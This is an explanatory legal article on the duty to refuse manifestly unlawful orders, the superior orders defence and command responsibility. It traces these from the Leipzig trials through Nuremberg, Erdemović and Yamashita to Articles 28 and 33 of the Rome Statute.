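# Command responsibility and the duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders

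## The two rules and how they fit together

Armies run on orders, and military law punishes soldiers who disobey them. Two rules of military and international criminal law set limits to this. Under the first, the duty to refuse, a subordinate must not carry out a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one whose illegality would be obvious to a person of ordinary sense and understanding. Under the second, command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable for crimes by his subordinates that he failed to prevent or punish. (Where the rule takes in civilian leaders too, lawyers speak of superior responsibility.)

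The first rule grew out of a long dispute over the superior orders defence, the plea that an accused is not guilty because he was obeying an order. The second covers crimes that soldiers commit without orders, which the first does not address. Both rules are based on the assumption that using force requires people. A leader who wants someone killed usually needs others to pass on the order or carry it out, and the law gives each of them a reason to stop.

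### One order, four people

Suppose a president orders a general to have a group of captured enemy soldiers shot. The general passes the order to a battalion commander, who passes it to a platoon, and a soldier fires.

The soldier's case is easy because he directly committed a war crime, and the order does not excuse him. Colangelo (2018), in *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders*, notes that the US Defense Department's law of war manual gives nearly the same example of a clearly illegal order: killing defenceless people who have submitted to American forces and are under their physical control.

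The other three never fired, but each gave an order, and a superior who orders a war crime is liable for it when his troops carry it out. The general and the battalion commander had also received the order before they gave it, so as subordinates they had a duty to refuse. In the High Command Case, an American tribunal that tried German generals after the Second World War held that field commanders do not become criminals by passing on an order unless the order was obviously criminal or the prosecution shows that they knew it was. An order to shoot prisoners is obviously criminal at every level of command, but an order to shell a building may not be if only headquarters knows that the building is full of refugees. Colangelo argues that only those with enough information to refuse can be liable for failing to, so a person's legal risk depends partly on his place in the chain of command.

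Nothing so far has depended on command responsibility, which matters when nobody gave an order or nobody can prove one. Suppose the president and the general said nothing, the platoon began killing prisoners on its own, and word reached the battalion commander. He is liable if he knew or had reason to know of the killings and did not take the necessary and reasonable measures in his power to stop them or to punish the killers. He must also have had effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the killings. A chaplain who hears the same rumour is not liable under this rule because he lacks that ability. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains that court's version of the rule.

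Both rules can also apply to the same person at once, so refusing may not be enough for an officer with troops. Suppose the battalion commander refuses the order, and the general bypasses him and instructs the platoon directly. The commander has done his duty as a subordinate. But if he still has effective control of the platoon, knows what it is about to do and does nothing to stop it, he is liable for the killings as a superior.

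### Three answers to the plea

Lawyers have taken three positions on whether following orders is a defence for a soldier. *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* (Garraway, 1999) traces them through the twentieth century. In 1906, Lassa Oppenheim treated obedience to orders as a complete defence in the first edition of his standard treatise on international law. He wrote that the soldiers may not be punished and that their commanders alone are responsible. That passage remained in the treatise until 1940.

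Judges had moved away from it well before then. In 1921 the German Supreme Court at Leipzig tried officers of a submarine that had fired on the lifeboats of a hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*. The court accepted that a subordinate need not question a superior's order and can normally assume it is legal, but not when everyone, including the accused, knows beyond any doubt that the order is against the law. Under this intermediate answer, the plea succeeds unless the order was manifestly unlawful.

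The strictest answer came in 1945, when Article 8 of the Charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the surviving Nazi leaders, ruled out the defence of superior orders and left orders only as a possible ground for a lighter sentence. Garraway argues that the drafters never meant this rule to apply to every private soldier. The American draft would have let the tribunal consider orders "either in defense or in mitigation", and the Soviet delegate, General Nikitchenko, doubted that it made sense to talk of major criminals carrying out a superior's order at all. Later tribunals tried lower-ranking defendants and softened the rule in practice. In the Hostage Case, which concerned German generals in occupied south-eastern Europe, the judges reasoned that a subordinate who did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that an order was illegal lacked the wrongful intent that a crime requires.

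The statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals nevertheless used the Nuremberg wording again in the 1990s. So when delegates met in Rome in 1998 to design a permanent court, both the strict answer and the intermediate one had respectable support.

### Article 33 of the Rome Statute

Article 33 of the *Rome Statute* takes an intermediate position. An order does not relieve the accused of responsibility unless three conditions are all met: the accused was legally obliged to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. A second paragraph declares orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity manifestly unlawful in every case, so the defence is available mainly for war crimes.

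Each condition excludes a different kind of defendant. The first excludes people who felt pressure but had no legal duty to obey, and Garraway suggests that this includes a government official who would merely have lost his job for refusing. The second depends on what the accused actually knew, while the third depends on what would have been obvious to anyone, so a soldier who sincerely thought it lawful to shoot prisoners still fails the third.

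Garraway's example of someone who can still use the defence is a private soldier issued with the wrong ammunition. The Statute makes it a war crime to use bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body, but few privates could recognise one. A private who loads what the army issues him has the defence because he has to obey, does not know that anything is wrong, and could not be expected to notice. If the armourer has told him what the rounds are, he fails the second condition, which is enough to lose him the defence.

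Even here the article may be redundant, as Garraway concedes, because the Statute elsewhere requires a mental element for its crimes, normally intent and knowledge. A private who does not know what his bullets do may lack that element, and so be not guilty even without Article 33. Garraway also finds it unclear how far the accused must prove the three conditions.

Critics saw Article 33 as a dangerous retreat from Nuremberg. Garraway, a British army lawyer, was defending a text he had helped negotiate as a member of his country's delegation at Rome, but his main reply is a good one. He argues that the ICC might one day try low-ranking soldiers, whereas Nuremberg tried leaders. More recent Italian work fits his reading. Ceccaroni (2026) treats the article as an excuse, meaning that the act remains wrong but the person escapes punishment because he lacked the means to perceive that the order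 was criminal. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, distinguishes orders that guide a subordinate from orders that coerce him. On that distinction, Article 33 looks like a rule for the first kind. A soldier who obeyed because his officer held a pistol to his head knew what he was doing, so he has to plead duress, which Article 33 leaves open.

### A lost defence, a duty and a right

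"Orders are no defence", "soldiers must refuse" and "soldiers may refuse" are easily confused, but they are three different propositions and do not all have the same source.

Article 33 only determines when a defendant loses the defence of superior orders, which a court decides after the event. It contains no instruction to soldiers, whereas a duty to refuse applies to a soldier before the order is carried out. Colangelo argues that if carrying out an order makes a person liable, that person has a duty not to carry it out, and with it a right to refuse. This argument works for orders whose execution is plainly a crime, but it doesn't establish a duty or right to refuse for a soldier who merely suspects that something is wrong.

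It is unclear whether international law itself imposes the duty to refuse. Sergio (2026), a military prosecutor in Verona, writes in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders* that the Geneva Conventions, the 1949 treaties that protect the victims of war, oblige soldiers to disobey orders contrary to the law of war. He cites no article for this, and Garraway's account of the negotiations is evidence against it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed a text on superior orders to the 1949 conference, but the delegates rejected it. One objection was that they had not come to work out international penal law. A similar draft won a majority at the conference that produced the 1977 Protocols to the Conventions, but not the two thirds it needed.

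The better basis is customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them and regard them as law. Four rules from the ICRC's large 2005 study of customary law matter here. Rule 152 makes superiors liable for war crimes that they order. Rule 153 sets out command responsibility. Rule 154 gives every combatant a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. Rule 155 separately denies the defence of superior orders to a subordinate who knew that the act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly unlawful. All four cover civil wars as well as wars between states. The study is not a treaty, so a government can challenge Rule 154 by disputing the evidence of state practice behind it. None of the four rules gives a soldier a right to refuse a doubtful order.

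A soldier has to look to national law for an explicit duty to refuse, and he may not find one there. Until 1978, Article 40 of the Italian military penal code held only the superior responsible for a criminal order, unless carrying it out was manifestly an offence, in which case the soldier was responsible too. He lost his defence, but the code did not explicitly require him to refuse. Italian courts later read that duty into the article when they tried German soldiers for wartime massacres such as the one at the Fosse Ardeatine in Rome. In 1978 parliament repealed Article 40 and made the duty explicit. A soldier who receives an order that is manifestly directed against the institutions of the state, or that would manifestly be a crime to carry out, must not execute it and must inform his superiors as soon as possible.

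If an order is not manifestly criminal, an Italian soldier who thinks it breaks the regulations must tell the superior who gave it, with reasons, and must carry it out if the superior confirms it. He is then exempt from liability if the order turns out to be unlawful. Some Italian scholars extend the duty to refuse to orders that are criminal but not manifestly so. For Sergio, liability in that case depends on the soldier's state of mind. A soldier is liable if he knew the order was criminal but lacks intent if he honestly misread the facts, though carelessness can still count against him. Recent Italian cases mostly concern soldiers who wrote false reports and blamed their superiors, and the judges have rejected that defence every time.

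On Sergio's account, German law comes closer to granting a real right to refuse. A German soldier may disobey an order that offends human dignity or serves no military purpose without committing an offence, and he must disobey one that would break the criminal law. The right to refuse covers only the first two kinds of order and does not extend to refusing on suspicion. The Australian discipline statute, quoted in Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, instead protects a person who obeyed an unlawful order unless he knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that it was unlawful. Walker-Munro adds that a soldier must ask for clarification when an order is ambiguous.

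### What a mistaken refusal costs

Soldiers in most armies may presume that an order is lawful, and in practice they should. An Italian military court, in its 2007 judgment on the massacres at Marzabotto, explained the old rule as a way to spare soldiers "painful assessments" and lost time when they had to act promptly. Colangelo thinks that military command would break down if subordinates second-guessed every order of debatable legality. Superiors also often have facts that their subordinates lack, which is another reason to presume that their orders are lawful.

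The presumption puts the risk of error on whoever refuses. An Italian soldier who disobeys an order that a court later finds lawful faces up to a year in military prison. The minimum is six months if he was on duty, and the maximum rises to five years if he disobeyed during a fire, an epidemic or other grave danger. If he obeys a doubtful order after his superior confirms it, he faces no punishment. A prudent soldier in doubt will therefore obey, which is the intended effect of the law.

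Some training for soldiers goes further than this. An ICRC training text states that they must refuse an order if they *believe* it is unlawful, which is a broader duty than the one in the ICRC's own Rule 154. An Italian private who followed that text and refused a doubtful order after his superior had confirmed it could end up before a military judge.

On paper, a manifestly unlawful order reverses the risks, because the soldier can be punished for obeying it but not for refusing. In practice, the government that gave the order often has the power to imprison those who refuse. In a judgment in the ICRC's casebook, the judges acknowledged that the rule makes a commander choose between punishment by his own lawless government for disobeying and lawful punishment for the crime. They did not excuse a commander who hoped that victory would erase the crime, and they offered him no protection in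 the meantime.

### War, and force at home

Whether an order is unlawful depends on which law applies. International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies in armed conflict between states or between a state and an organised armed group. It allows a soldier to shoot an enemy combatant who poses no threat to him at that moment. Riots and ordinary crime are not armed conflict, so a government responding to them must follow human rights law, which forbids arbitrary killing, and its own criminal code.

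The standard for lethal force is then far stricter. Sergio describes it for Italian troops on missions abroad, to whom Italy applies its peacetime military code unless the government decides otherwise. Outside self-defence, those troops rely on rules of engagement, which set out when they may use force. He maintains that such rules never authorise lethal force without an immediate danger to someone's safety. Soldiers must try milder means first and give a warning. An order to open fire on the men at the gate can therefore be manifestly unlawful in a city square even if it would be routine in a war.

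The change of law also affects which rules protect the people in the square. War crimes exist only in armed conflict, so Rules 152 to 155 no longer apply. Genocide and crimes against humanity can be committed in peacetime, but a crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and a single order to fire on a crowd may not amount to one. That leaves national law, and national codes differ on the orders a ruler might give against his own country. Italy's duty to refuse covers orders manifestly directed against the institutions of the state, even if they don't involve shooting anyone. Neither Article 33 nor the four customary rules contains such a provision.

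## Nuremberg: obeying orders is no defence

The rule that obeying orders is no defence predates the Allies' use of it in 1945. German military law had contained a version of it since 1872, and in 1921 a German court convicted two German naval officers even though they had acted under orders.

In the *Llandovery Castle* case, the submarine commander Patzig had torpedoed the hospital ship in June 1918 and then given the order to fire on its lifeboats. *War Criminals*, a press report of the time in Papers Past, put the dead at 234 of the 258 people on board. Patzig disappeared after the war, so the Supreme Court at Leipzig tried two of his lieutenants, Dithmar and Boldt, who argued in their defence that they had followed his order. The judges said professional naval officers knew perfectly well that nobody may kill defenceless people. "They should, therefore, have refused to obey," the judges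 concluded, in the translation in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 9*. The court thus rejected the two men's defence and also held that they had had a duty to refuse.

Both men got only four years, for manslaughter rather than murder, because the court thought they had acted on impulse, according to *Die New York Times zum Kriegsverbrecherprozess 1921*, a reprint of the newspaper's coverage. By 1922 Dithmar was on the run. The Leipzig court had also acquitted another submarine commander, Neumann, who sank the hospital ship *Dover Castle* on orders from the German Admiralty. Papers Past's *The Leipzig Trials* reports that the Admiralty gave the order because, it said, the British were using hospital ships to carry troops and munitions. The two verdicts are compatible because a submarine commander could believe that claim about a ship, but it was no reason to shoot at survivors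 in a lifeboat.

### Article 8 and the moral choice test

The Leipzig judges had considered what the subordinate knew. Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter has no such test and lets judges count orders only towards a lighter sentence. Article 7, also included in Cambridge University Press' *Nuremberg Charter excerpts*, rules out official position, even that of a head of state, as either a defence or a reason to reduce the sentence.

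In its 1946 judgment, the Tribunal added a qualification. The true test, in the text reproduced by the history site PHDN, is "whether moral choice was in fact possible", not whether an order existed. The judges did not define moral choice, but the natural reading is that an order alone excuses nobody, though a threat behind it might. A later Nuremberg tribunal read it that way in a judgment held by the Mazal Library, treating an order as a complete defence where the recipient had no moral choice except to comply.

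Wilhelm Keitel, the chief of the High Command of the German armed forces, had directed the use of Russian prisoners of war in the arms industry and ordered French, Dutch and Belgian citizens to work on coastal fortifications. He did not deny his part in these acts but argued that he was a soldier under orders. The judges replied that Article 8 ruled this out as a defence. They also refused to reduce his sentence because, in the extract on TracesOfWar, the crimes were "so shocking and extensive", and he had committed them consciously and without military excuse. The Tribunal did not need to apply its test of whether he could have chosen otherwise. American judges had to work out what would count as a real lack of choice in the twelve further trials held at Nuremberg.

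### The Einsatzgruppen trial: obedience and fear

One of those trials concerned the leaders of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS and police units that murdered Jews and others behind the eastern front. Control Council Law No. 10, the Allied statute for these trials, repeated Article 8's rule. The defendants argued that a crime requires intent and that soldiers under orders have no will of their own.

The judges thought it absurd that a soldier should have to obey every order. If he did, a sergeant could order a corporal to shoot the lieutenant, and the corporal would be blameless. A soldier must obey only lawful orders that concern his military duty and that his superior has authority to give. The judges called him "a reasoning agent", according to Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, and did not expect him to respond like a piece of machinery.

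The Nuremberg judges were more lenient about crimes committed out of fear than their reputation now suggests. They held that no law requires an innocent man to give up his life or suffer serious harm to avoid committing a crime that he condemns. Military Tribunal II's *Nuremberg Trials* requires the threat to be "imminent, real and inevitable", although the danger need not be as close as a pistol at the head. A man who agrees with the purpose of the order cannot plead that it forced him, even if he came to accept it only later.

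This second requirement is hard to apply and perhaps wrong. A man may hate his victims and still shoot only because he will die if he doesn't. The difficulty hardly mattered in this case because the defendants could not show a threat. Otto Ohlendorf, who had commanded one of the four groups, testified that he had excused some men from the shootings and sent others back to Germany. An army chief of staff had told him that he would ask for Ohlendorf's dismissal if Ohlendorf did not cooperate. The judges took this to mean that refusing would have got him out of the job. Another witness said that the head of a different group sent home or reassigned men who were "too soft". The witness admitted that this might not have been true everywhere. The judges replied that a defendant who had never asked for release could not rely on that uncertainty.

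The judges also used the defendants' own character evidence against them. Several had produced affidavits about how bravely they had opposed the Nazi party. Werner Braune, for instance, had cancelled orders and released hostages while serving in Norway, and nobody had punished him. But he could not name one Jewish victim he had let go in Russia. The judges concluded that these men resisted orders they disliked and carried out the ones they agreed with.

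Some defendants argued that refusal would have achieved nothing because their successors would have done the killing. The court answered that it was trying each man for his own guilt. It also said that no defendant could know what his successor would have done, and that a series of refusals might have made the order ineffective. In any case, it said, "no execution would have taken place that day". This last answer is the strongest against a commander, whose unit would have had to wait for a new one, but it is much weaker against one rifleman among ten. Ohlendorf was sentenced to death and executed.

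### The High Command trial: who handles an order

The trial of Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb and other senior officers, which ended in October 1948, produced the fullest legal account of the intermediary, meaning anyone who must pass on an order or take some action before force is used. Prosecutors charged fourteen men. One killed himself during the trial, and the judges convicted eleven of the other thirteen of war crimes and crimes against humanity. Much of the case concerned a few written orders. Under the Commissar Order, German troops killed captured Soviet political officers. The Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order removed civilians in the occupied Soviet territories from the jurisdiction of courts-martial and let officers have suspects shot.

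The defendants blamed Hitler, whose decrees had the force of law. United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) reproduces the judges' reply. If his orders were a defence, all the guilt would be his alone, and it would have vanished with him in his bunker. A state cannot plan anything, feel fear or be deterred, because it is only a legal concept. The only way to restrain it is to restrain the people who make its policies and carry them out. The argument depends on there being such people to deter. (Later German courts found a way to treat leaders themselves as committing crimes through others, in the cases over the inner German border.)

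A commander was criminally responsible for issuing an order only if it was obviously criminal or he knew it was, whether the idea was his own or came from above. The judges described field commanders as "soldiers—not lawyers" who had limited legal advice and could presume that somebody higher up had checked an order's legality. They applied this reasoning to orders to use prisoners of war to build fortifications. The law on such work was uncertain, so a commander could rely on his superiors unless the work put the prisoners in danger.

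The Commission's commentary points out that the High Command judges, in ruling on the fortification orders, had in effect made superior orders a complete defence, although under Law No. 10 orders could only reduce a sentence. On this reading, the judgment is closer to the Leipzig rule of 1921 than to Article 8.

The judges rejected the prosecution's argument that a commander should be liable for transmitting a criminal order in any way. A commander who sends an order down his own chain of command adds his authority to it and helps to carry it out. But often an order merely went through a commander's headquarters on its way to the troops, and his staff forwarded it as routine without showing it to him. His superiors had then bypassed him, and he was not liable for the forwarding. The prosecution therefore also had to prove that the commander himself had put the order into his chain of command.

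Von Leeb was convicted and sentenced to three years in prison for his part in transmitting and applying the Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order, although he was no Nazi and the prosecution produced no criminal order with his signature on it. Some of the order's wording was ambiguous, but the judges found that its terms would lead to illegal killings, and that commanders who passed it on without safeguards were responsible for what followed. Those executed under it included a nineteen-year-old girl who had written a song mocking the invaders. One clause allowed senior commanders to remove the order's arbitrary provisions from their areas, but none of them used it.

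Sometimes a criminal order reached a commander's troops without going through him. The judges listed four ways he could respond. He could try to countermand the order, but he had no authority to do so, and Hitler would probably have enforced it more harshly. He could resign, but armies rarely permit that in wartime. He could quietly sabotage the order by word of mouth, but only on a small scale. Or he could do nothing. The judges conceded that the first three options were close to useless, but they still held that an officer violates international law if he merely stands by while his subordinates carry out an order he knows to be criminal.

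That is a harsh position, and the judges did not fully explain it. They relied on the statute, under which a superior's order could only reduce the sentence. The best argument for their view is that a commander who does nothing gives his troops the impression that he approves. The judges distinguished the case of the Japanese general Yamashita, the subject of the next section, because nobody above him appeared to have restricted his authority.

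Staff officers who drafted orders argued that they commanded nobody and that only the commander was responsible for what went out in his name. The judges accepted the first point but rejected the second. Somebody had to turn Hitler's idea into a military order, with definitions, procedures and a distribution list, before soldiers could act on it. A staff officer who puts a criminal idea into the form of an order, or personally sees that the order reaches the units concerned, therefore commits a crime himself.

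A chief of staff, however, has no command authority, so he is liable only for what he did, not for failing to stop crimes. The judges applied this rule to General Otto Woehler, chief of staff of the German 11th Army. He knew that his army had received the Commissar Order and was carrying it out, but the prosecution could not show that he had helped to transmit it, so the responsibility lay with his commander. In September 1941, though, he signed an order to shoot civilians, including boys and girls, who were "sufficiently suspect" of espionage or partisan activity. He also assigned Einsatzgruppen units to particular places, knowing what they did there. A chief of staff would normally issue such orders without consulting his commander, and the judges found Woehler guilty for both and sentenced him to eight years in prison.

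Rudolf Lehmann was the senior lawyer at the High Command of the German armed forces. His counsel argued that he could not have given an order to a single soldier. The prosecutors answered that nobody could have given the individual orders without the general ones he drafted. The judges largely agreed. They called him "the major craftsman" of the final form of the Night and Fog Decree, under which prisoners from occupied countries disappeared into Germany. They also convicted him over the Commando Order, an order to kill captured commandos, because he had helped to produce it, even though they found no provision that he had made worse. He received seven years, while General Walter Warlimont, who had contributed to both the Commissar Order and the Commando Order, received a life sentence.

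The judges also rejected the idea that staff officers were merely clerks because several defendants had boasted of softening their superiors' wishes in the interests of legality and humanity. The judges said that officers with that much influence were responsible for what they wrote.

Before the High Command Case, another American tribunal had acquitted two staff officers, Foertsch and von Geitner, in the Hostage Case, although their duties included preparing or distributing criminal orders. The High Command judges said those acquittals rested on their particular facts. The Commission suggested that one such fact was that a separate legal department had done the detailed drafting. Of the staff officers convicted in the High Command Case, Woehler left prison in 1951 and Warlimont in 1954, according to Military Wiki.

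### Retroactive law and victors' justice

Defence lawyers objected that the Allies had written the law after the events, which was a serious objection to the charge of waging aggressive war. Otto Stahmer, speaking for all the defendants at the first trial, granted that humanity wanted to punish those who start unjust wars, but denied that this was "existing international law". The Robert H. Jackson Center's *Nuremberg in Retrospect* quotes him alongside a German critic, Hans Ehard, who also thought Nuremberg had not applied existing law.

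The Tribunal gave two replies to the objection that the Charter was retroactive. The first, quoted in *War Crimes Trials at Nuremberg*, was that the Charter expressed existing international law, including treaties in which states had renounced aggressive war. The second was that Germany had surrendered unconditionally, which gave the victorious countries the sovereign power to legislate for it (International Military Tribunal, 1946). The second reply explains why the Allies could make law for Germany in 1945, but not why that law could apply to acts as far back as 1939.

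The defendants had a weaker case on superior orders. Article 47 of the German Military Penal Code of 1872 made a subordinate liable as an accomplice if he knew that an order aimed at a crime. The High Command judges even found a May 1944 article against Allied airmen in which Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, declared that no military law excuses a soldier who commits a despicable crime and blames his superior.

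Even so, the Charter was stricter than this older law, because Article 47 required knowledge and Article 8 did not. The American position had also changed. Until 1944, under paragraph 347 of the US Army's rules of land warfare, individual members of the forces would not be punished for war crimes committed on orders, but their commanders might be. The Einsatzgruppen judges replied that "individuals" meant the troops in a unit and that the defendants were all commanders, who could be punished even under the old text. That reasoning would not have applied to a private who fired on their orders.

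The complaint of victors' justice had a factual basis. All three High Command judges were American, as US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *High Command Trial* (1948) records, and the Soviet Union had helped to make the law while itself accused of aggressive war. The judges declined to decide whether those accusations were true. They reasoned, in a passage reprinted in United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of Wilhelm von Leeb and Thirteen Others* (1949), that an accused does not clear himself by showing that somebody else committed a similar crime. That is correct about his guilt, but it does not address the unfairness of prosecuting only one side.

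The judges sometimes ruled in a defendant's favour under law they disliked. Von Leeb had approved the use of artillery to stop civilians fleeing besieged Leningrad. The tribunal remarked that "we might wish the law were otherwise", but found that the law of sieges allowed this and that he had committed no crime on that charge. It also acquitted every defendant of aggressive war because none of them had made policy.

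### The Nuremberg Principles

In 1950 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts, restated the law of the Charter and the judgment as a set of principles, which is printed in Nuremberg Municipal Museums' *Birth of international criminal law*. Under Principle I, anyone who commits a crime under international law is responsible for it and liable to punishment. Under Principle III, heads of state and responsible government officials are not exempt because of their position. Under Principle IV, an order from a government or superior does not relieve a person of responsibility, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

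Principle IV thus turned the Tribunal's remark about moral choice into a condition of the rule but, like the Tribunal, did not define moral choice. It does not specify how grave or immediate a threat must be to rule out moral choice. It also does not address the soldier who was free to refuse but did not know that the order was illegal, the main concern of the Leipzig court and later of Article 33 of the *Rome Statute*. It does not settle whether a man who faces death if he refuses may kill innocent people to save himself.

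### Erdemović: kill or be killed

The Yugoslavia tribunal had to answer that last question in 1997. Dražen Erdemović was a young soldier in the Bosnian Serb army. In July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, his unit shot groups of Muslim men and boys who had been bused to a farm. He estimated he had killed about seventy people himself. He told the tribunal that he had at first refused, and that his superiors had told him to hand over his rifle and line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them. The prosecution had known little of his part before he confessed. He pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity and received ten years.

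On appeal, the judges held by three to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier charged with war crimes or crimes against humanity that involve killing innocent people, though it can reduce his sentence. The majority found no settled rule of customary law either way, since common-law countries such as England generally refuse the defence to killers and many civil-law countries allow it. Judges McDonald and Vohrah, both in the majority, therefore relied openly on policy. They argued that international criminal law exists to protect the defenceless, and that armed groups could exploit a rule that acquits anyone who kills under threat. They added that society can expect a soldier to accept more risk of death than a civilian.

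The presiding judge, Antonio Cassese, "radically" disagreed. In *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997), he objected to importing the English approach into an international court and argued that past war crimes cases did not support a special exception for killing. He would have applied the ordinary requirements of duress: the threat to life or limb must be immediate, there must be no adequate way to escape it, the accused must not have got into the situation voluntarily, and the crime must not be out of proportion to the threat.

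Proportionality is the difficult requirement, because one life is not worth more than another and Erdemović had killed about seventy people. Cassese answered that refusing would have saved nobody, since the firing squad would have shot Erdemović along with the victims. He thought the defence might succeed in such a case and that criminal law should not demand martyrdom.

This resembles the argument about successors that the Einsatzgruppen judges had rejected, but those defendants faced no serious threat and used their replaceability as the whole excuse. Cassese considered replaceability only after the accused had proved that he would have been killed for refusing. His argument seems better than the majority's on how much blame one man in that position deserves. Its weakness is that every member of a firing squad can make it. Each of ten men can truthfully say that his refusal alone would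 not have stopped the killing, even though it might have stopped if all ten had refused.

The appeal judges also found that Erdemović had not understood his plea, and sent the case back. He pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime, and in 1998 a new trial chamber accepted that he had acted under duress and sentenced him to five years. The *Rome Statute*, adopted that same year, did not follow the majority's rule. Article 31 allows a defence of duress, with no exception for killing, to a person who acts necessarily and reasonably to avoid a threat of imminent death or serious injury, as long as he does not intend to cause greater harm than he is trying to avoid.

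## Yamashita and Bemba: commanders answer for their troops

General Tomoyuki Yamashita went on trial in Manila in October 1945. American prosecutors charged him with disregarding his duty to control his troops in the Philippines, and so permitting them to commit atrocities. They did not charge him with ordering any killing, or even with knowing of one. In the cases discussed earlier, Dražen Erdemović had shot people himself, and most of the men convicted in the High Command Case had issued or drafted orders.

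Yamashita took command in the Philippines on 9 October 1944, eleven days before American forces landed on Leyte. He decided not to defend Manila, moved his headquarters to the mountains far to the north, and ordered his forces out of the city. Rear Admiral Sanji Iwabuchi stayed behind with a large force, mostly naval troops. In the battle of February 1945 his men raped and murdered civilians in homes, churches and hospitals. Around 100,000 civilians died in the city, some of them under American shellfire. The prosecutors alleged that Japanese troops had also mistreated and killed more than 25,000 civilians in Batangas province, south of Manila.

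Yamashita's lawyers said he had known nothing of the crimes. They argued that American attacks had wrecked his communications, and that he had no power to discipline the naval troops because they came under him only for fighting on land. The prosecutors replied that crimes on such a scale could only have happened if he had secretly ordered or deliberately allowed them.

The military commission, made up of five American generals who were not lawyers, did not choose between these accounts. It found that the atrocities were not sporadic, that Japanese officers had often supervised them, and that Yamashita had failed to provide the effective control the circumstances required. The generals said it was absurd to call a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers commits a murder, but that he may be criminally liable if murder and rape are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover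 and control them. They sentenced Yamashita to hang on 7 December 1945.

### The Supreme Court and the two dissents

In February 1946 six justices of the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. Chief Justice Harlan Stone held that the law of war obliges a commander to take such measures as are within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect prisoners and civilians. He found this duty in treaties such as the Hague rules of 1907, under which a lawful fighting force must have a commander responsible for his subordinates. Without such a duty, he reasoned, the law would largely fail to protect civilians. But Stone left the military authorities to weigh the evidence, so the Court never decided whether Yamashita had any means of controlling Iwabuchi's men.

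Justice Frank Murphy dissented because he could find no precedent for the charge. He sarcastically summarized it as the Americans condemning Yamashita for losing control of his men after they had done everything possible to destroy his communications and that control. He warned that the decision might one day seal the fate of an American president and his military advisers. Justice Wiley Rutledge mainly objected to how the trial was conducted. The commission had admitted hearsay and written statements from people whom the defence could not question. It had also refused the defence more time when the prosecution added 59 allegations to the original 64 as the trial opened.

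A week later, in *Application of Homma* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on its Yamashita ruling to reject a petition from another Japanese general, Masaharu Homma. Murphy and Rutledge dissented again. The Americans hanged Yamashita on 23 February.

### Position or fault

Lawyers still disagree about why the commission convicted Yamashita. Murphy thought it punished him for being the general of soldiers who committed atrocities, without anyone having to show what he could have done about them. Defenders of the verdict think the commission found him personally at fault, because officers had supervised crimes across the islands for months and a general who tried to find out could hardly have missed them.

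The commission's wording fits both readings because the commission never specified what Yamashita knew, when he knew it, or what he should have done. The Supreme Court's rule is easier to defend than the conviction. If a commander only has to take measures within his power, a general with broken communications and no disciplinary authority over the navy may not have breached his duty.

Later courts required personal fault. In 1948 the High Command judges held that an officer was not guilty merely because of his place in the chain of command. He had to have personally failed in his duty, and if he had only failed to supervise, his neglect had to be so gross that it amounted to acquiescence. The Hostage Case judges added that a commander cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports that reached his headquarters. In 1977 the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions put the rule into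 a treaty. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible if they knew of a subordinate's crime, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that he was committing or about to commit one, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it.

### The three elements

The Yugoslavia tribunal gave the rule its modern form in the Čelebići case, with a trial judgment in 1998 and an appeal in 2001. In 1992 Bosnian Muslim and Croat forces had held Serbs in a prison camp at Čelebići, in central Bosnia, where guards tortured, raped and killed detainees. For a superior to be liable for such crimes, the judges required three elements:

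1. a superior-subordinate relationship, in which the superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime;
2. knowledge, or reason to know, that a subordinate was about to commit the crime or had committed it;
3. a failure to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the perpetrator.

Effective control depends on facts more than on titles. The prosecution had no document appointing Zdravko Mucić commander of the camp, but the tribunal convicted him as the guards' superior because he ran the camp and they obeyed him. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated Bosnian forces in the area, because his influence did not give him the power to stop or punish the guards.

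The Čelebići appeal judges read "reason to know" narrowly, holding that a superior must have had information that put him on notice. The information could be general, such as word that some of his soldiers were violent or had been drinking before a mission. But the judges would not convict a superior merely because he had neglected to collect information. Yamashita's commission had faulted him for making no effective attempt to discover the crimes, which would not be enough to convict him under the Čelebići test.

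### Article 28: soldiers and civilians

The *Rome Statute* keeps the three elements but divides superiors into two groups. Article 28(a) applies to military commanders and people effectively acting as military commanders. They are liable if they "either knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of the crimes (reprinted in *Prosecutor v. Bemba*, International Law Reports). Article 28(b) applies to all other superiors and sets a more lenient standard.

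| Rule | Superior | Knowledge required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Čelebići | Military or civilian | Knew, or had information that put him on notice |
| Article 28(a) | Military commander, or a person effectively acting as one | Knew, or should have known in the circumstances |
| Article 28(b) | Any other superior | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |

Suppose a general and the civilian head of a security agency each control an armed unit, and each tells his staff to stop sending him reports about it. Both units then start killing prisoners. The general is probably liable, because a commander who did his job would have known. The agency head has a better defence, because he may not have consciously disregarded anything if no information reached him. But a court could well decide that he gave the instruction because he had already heard enough to suspect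 such crimes. Article 28(b) also requires that the crimes concerned activities within the civilian's effective responsibility and control. The usual justification is that an army commands its soldiers day and night, while a civilian employer has no such control over his staff outside work.

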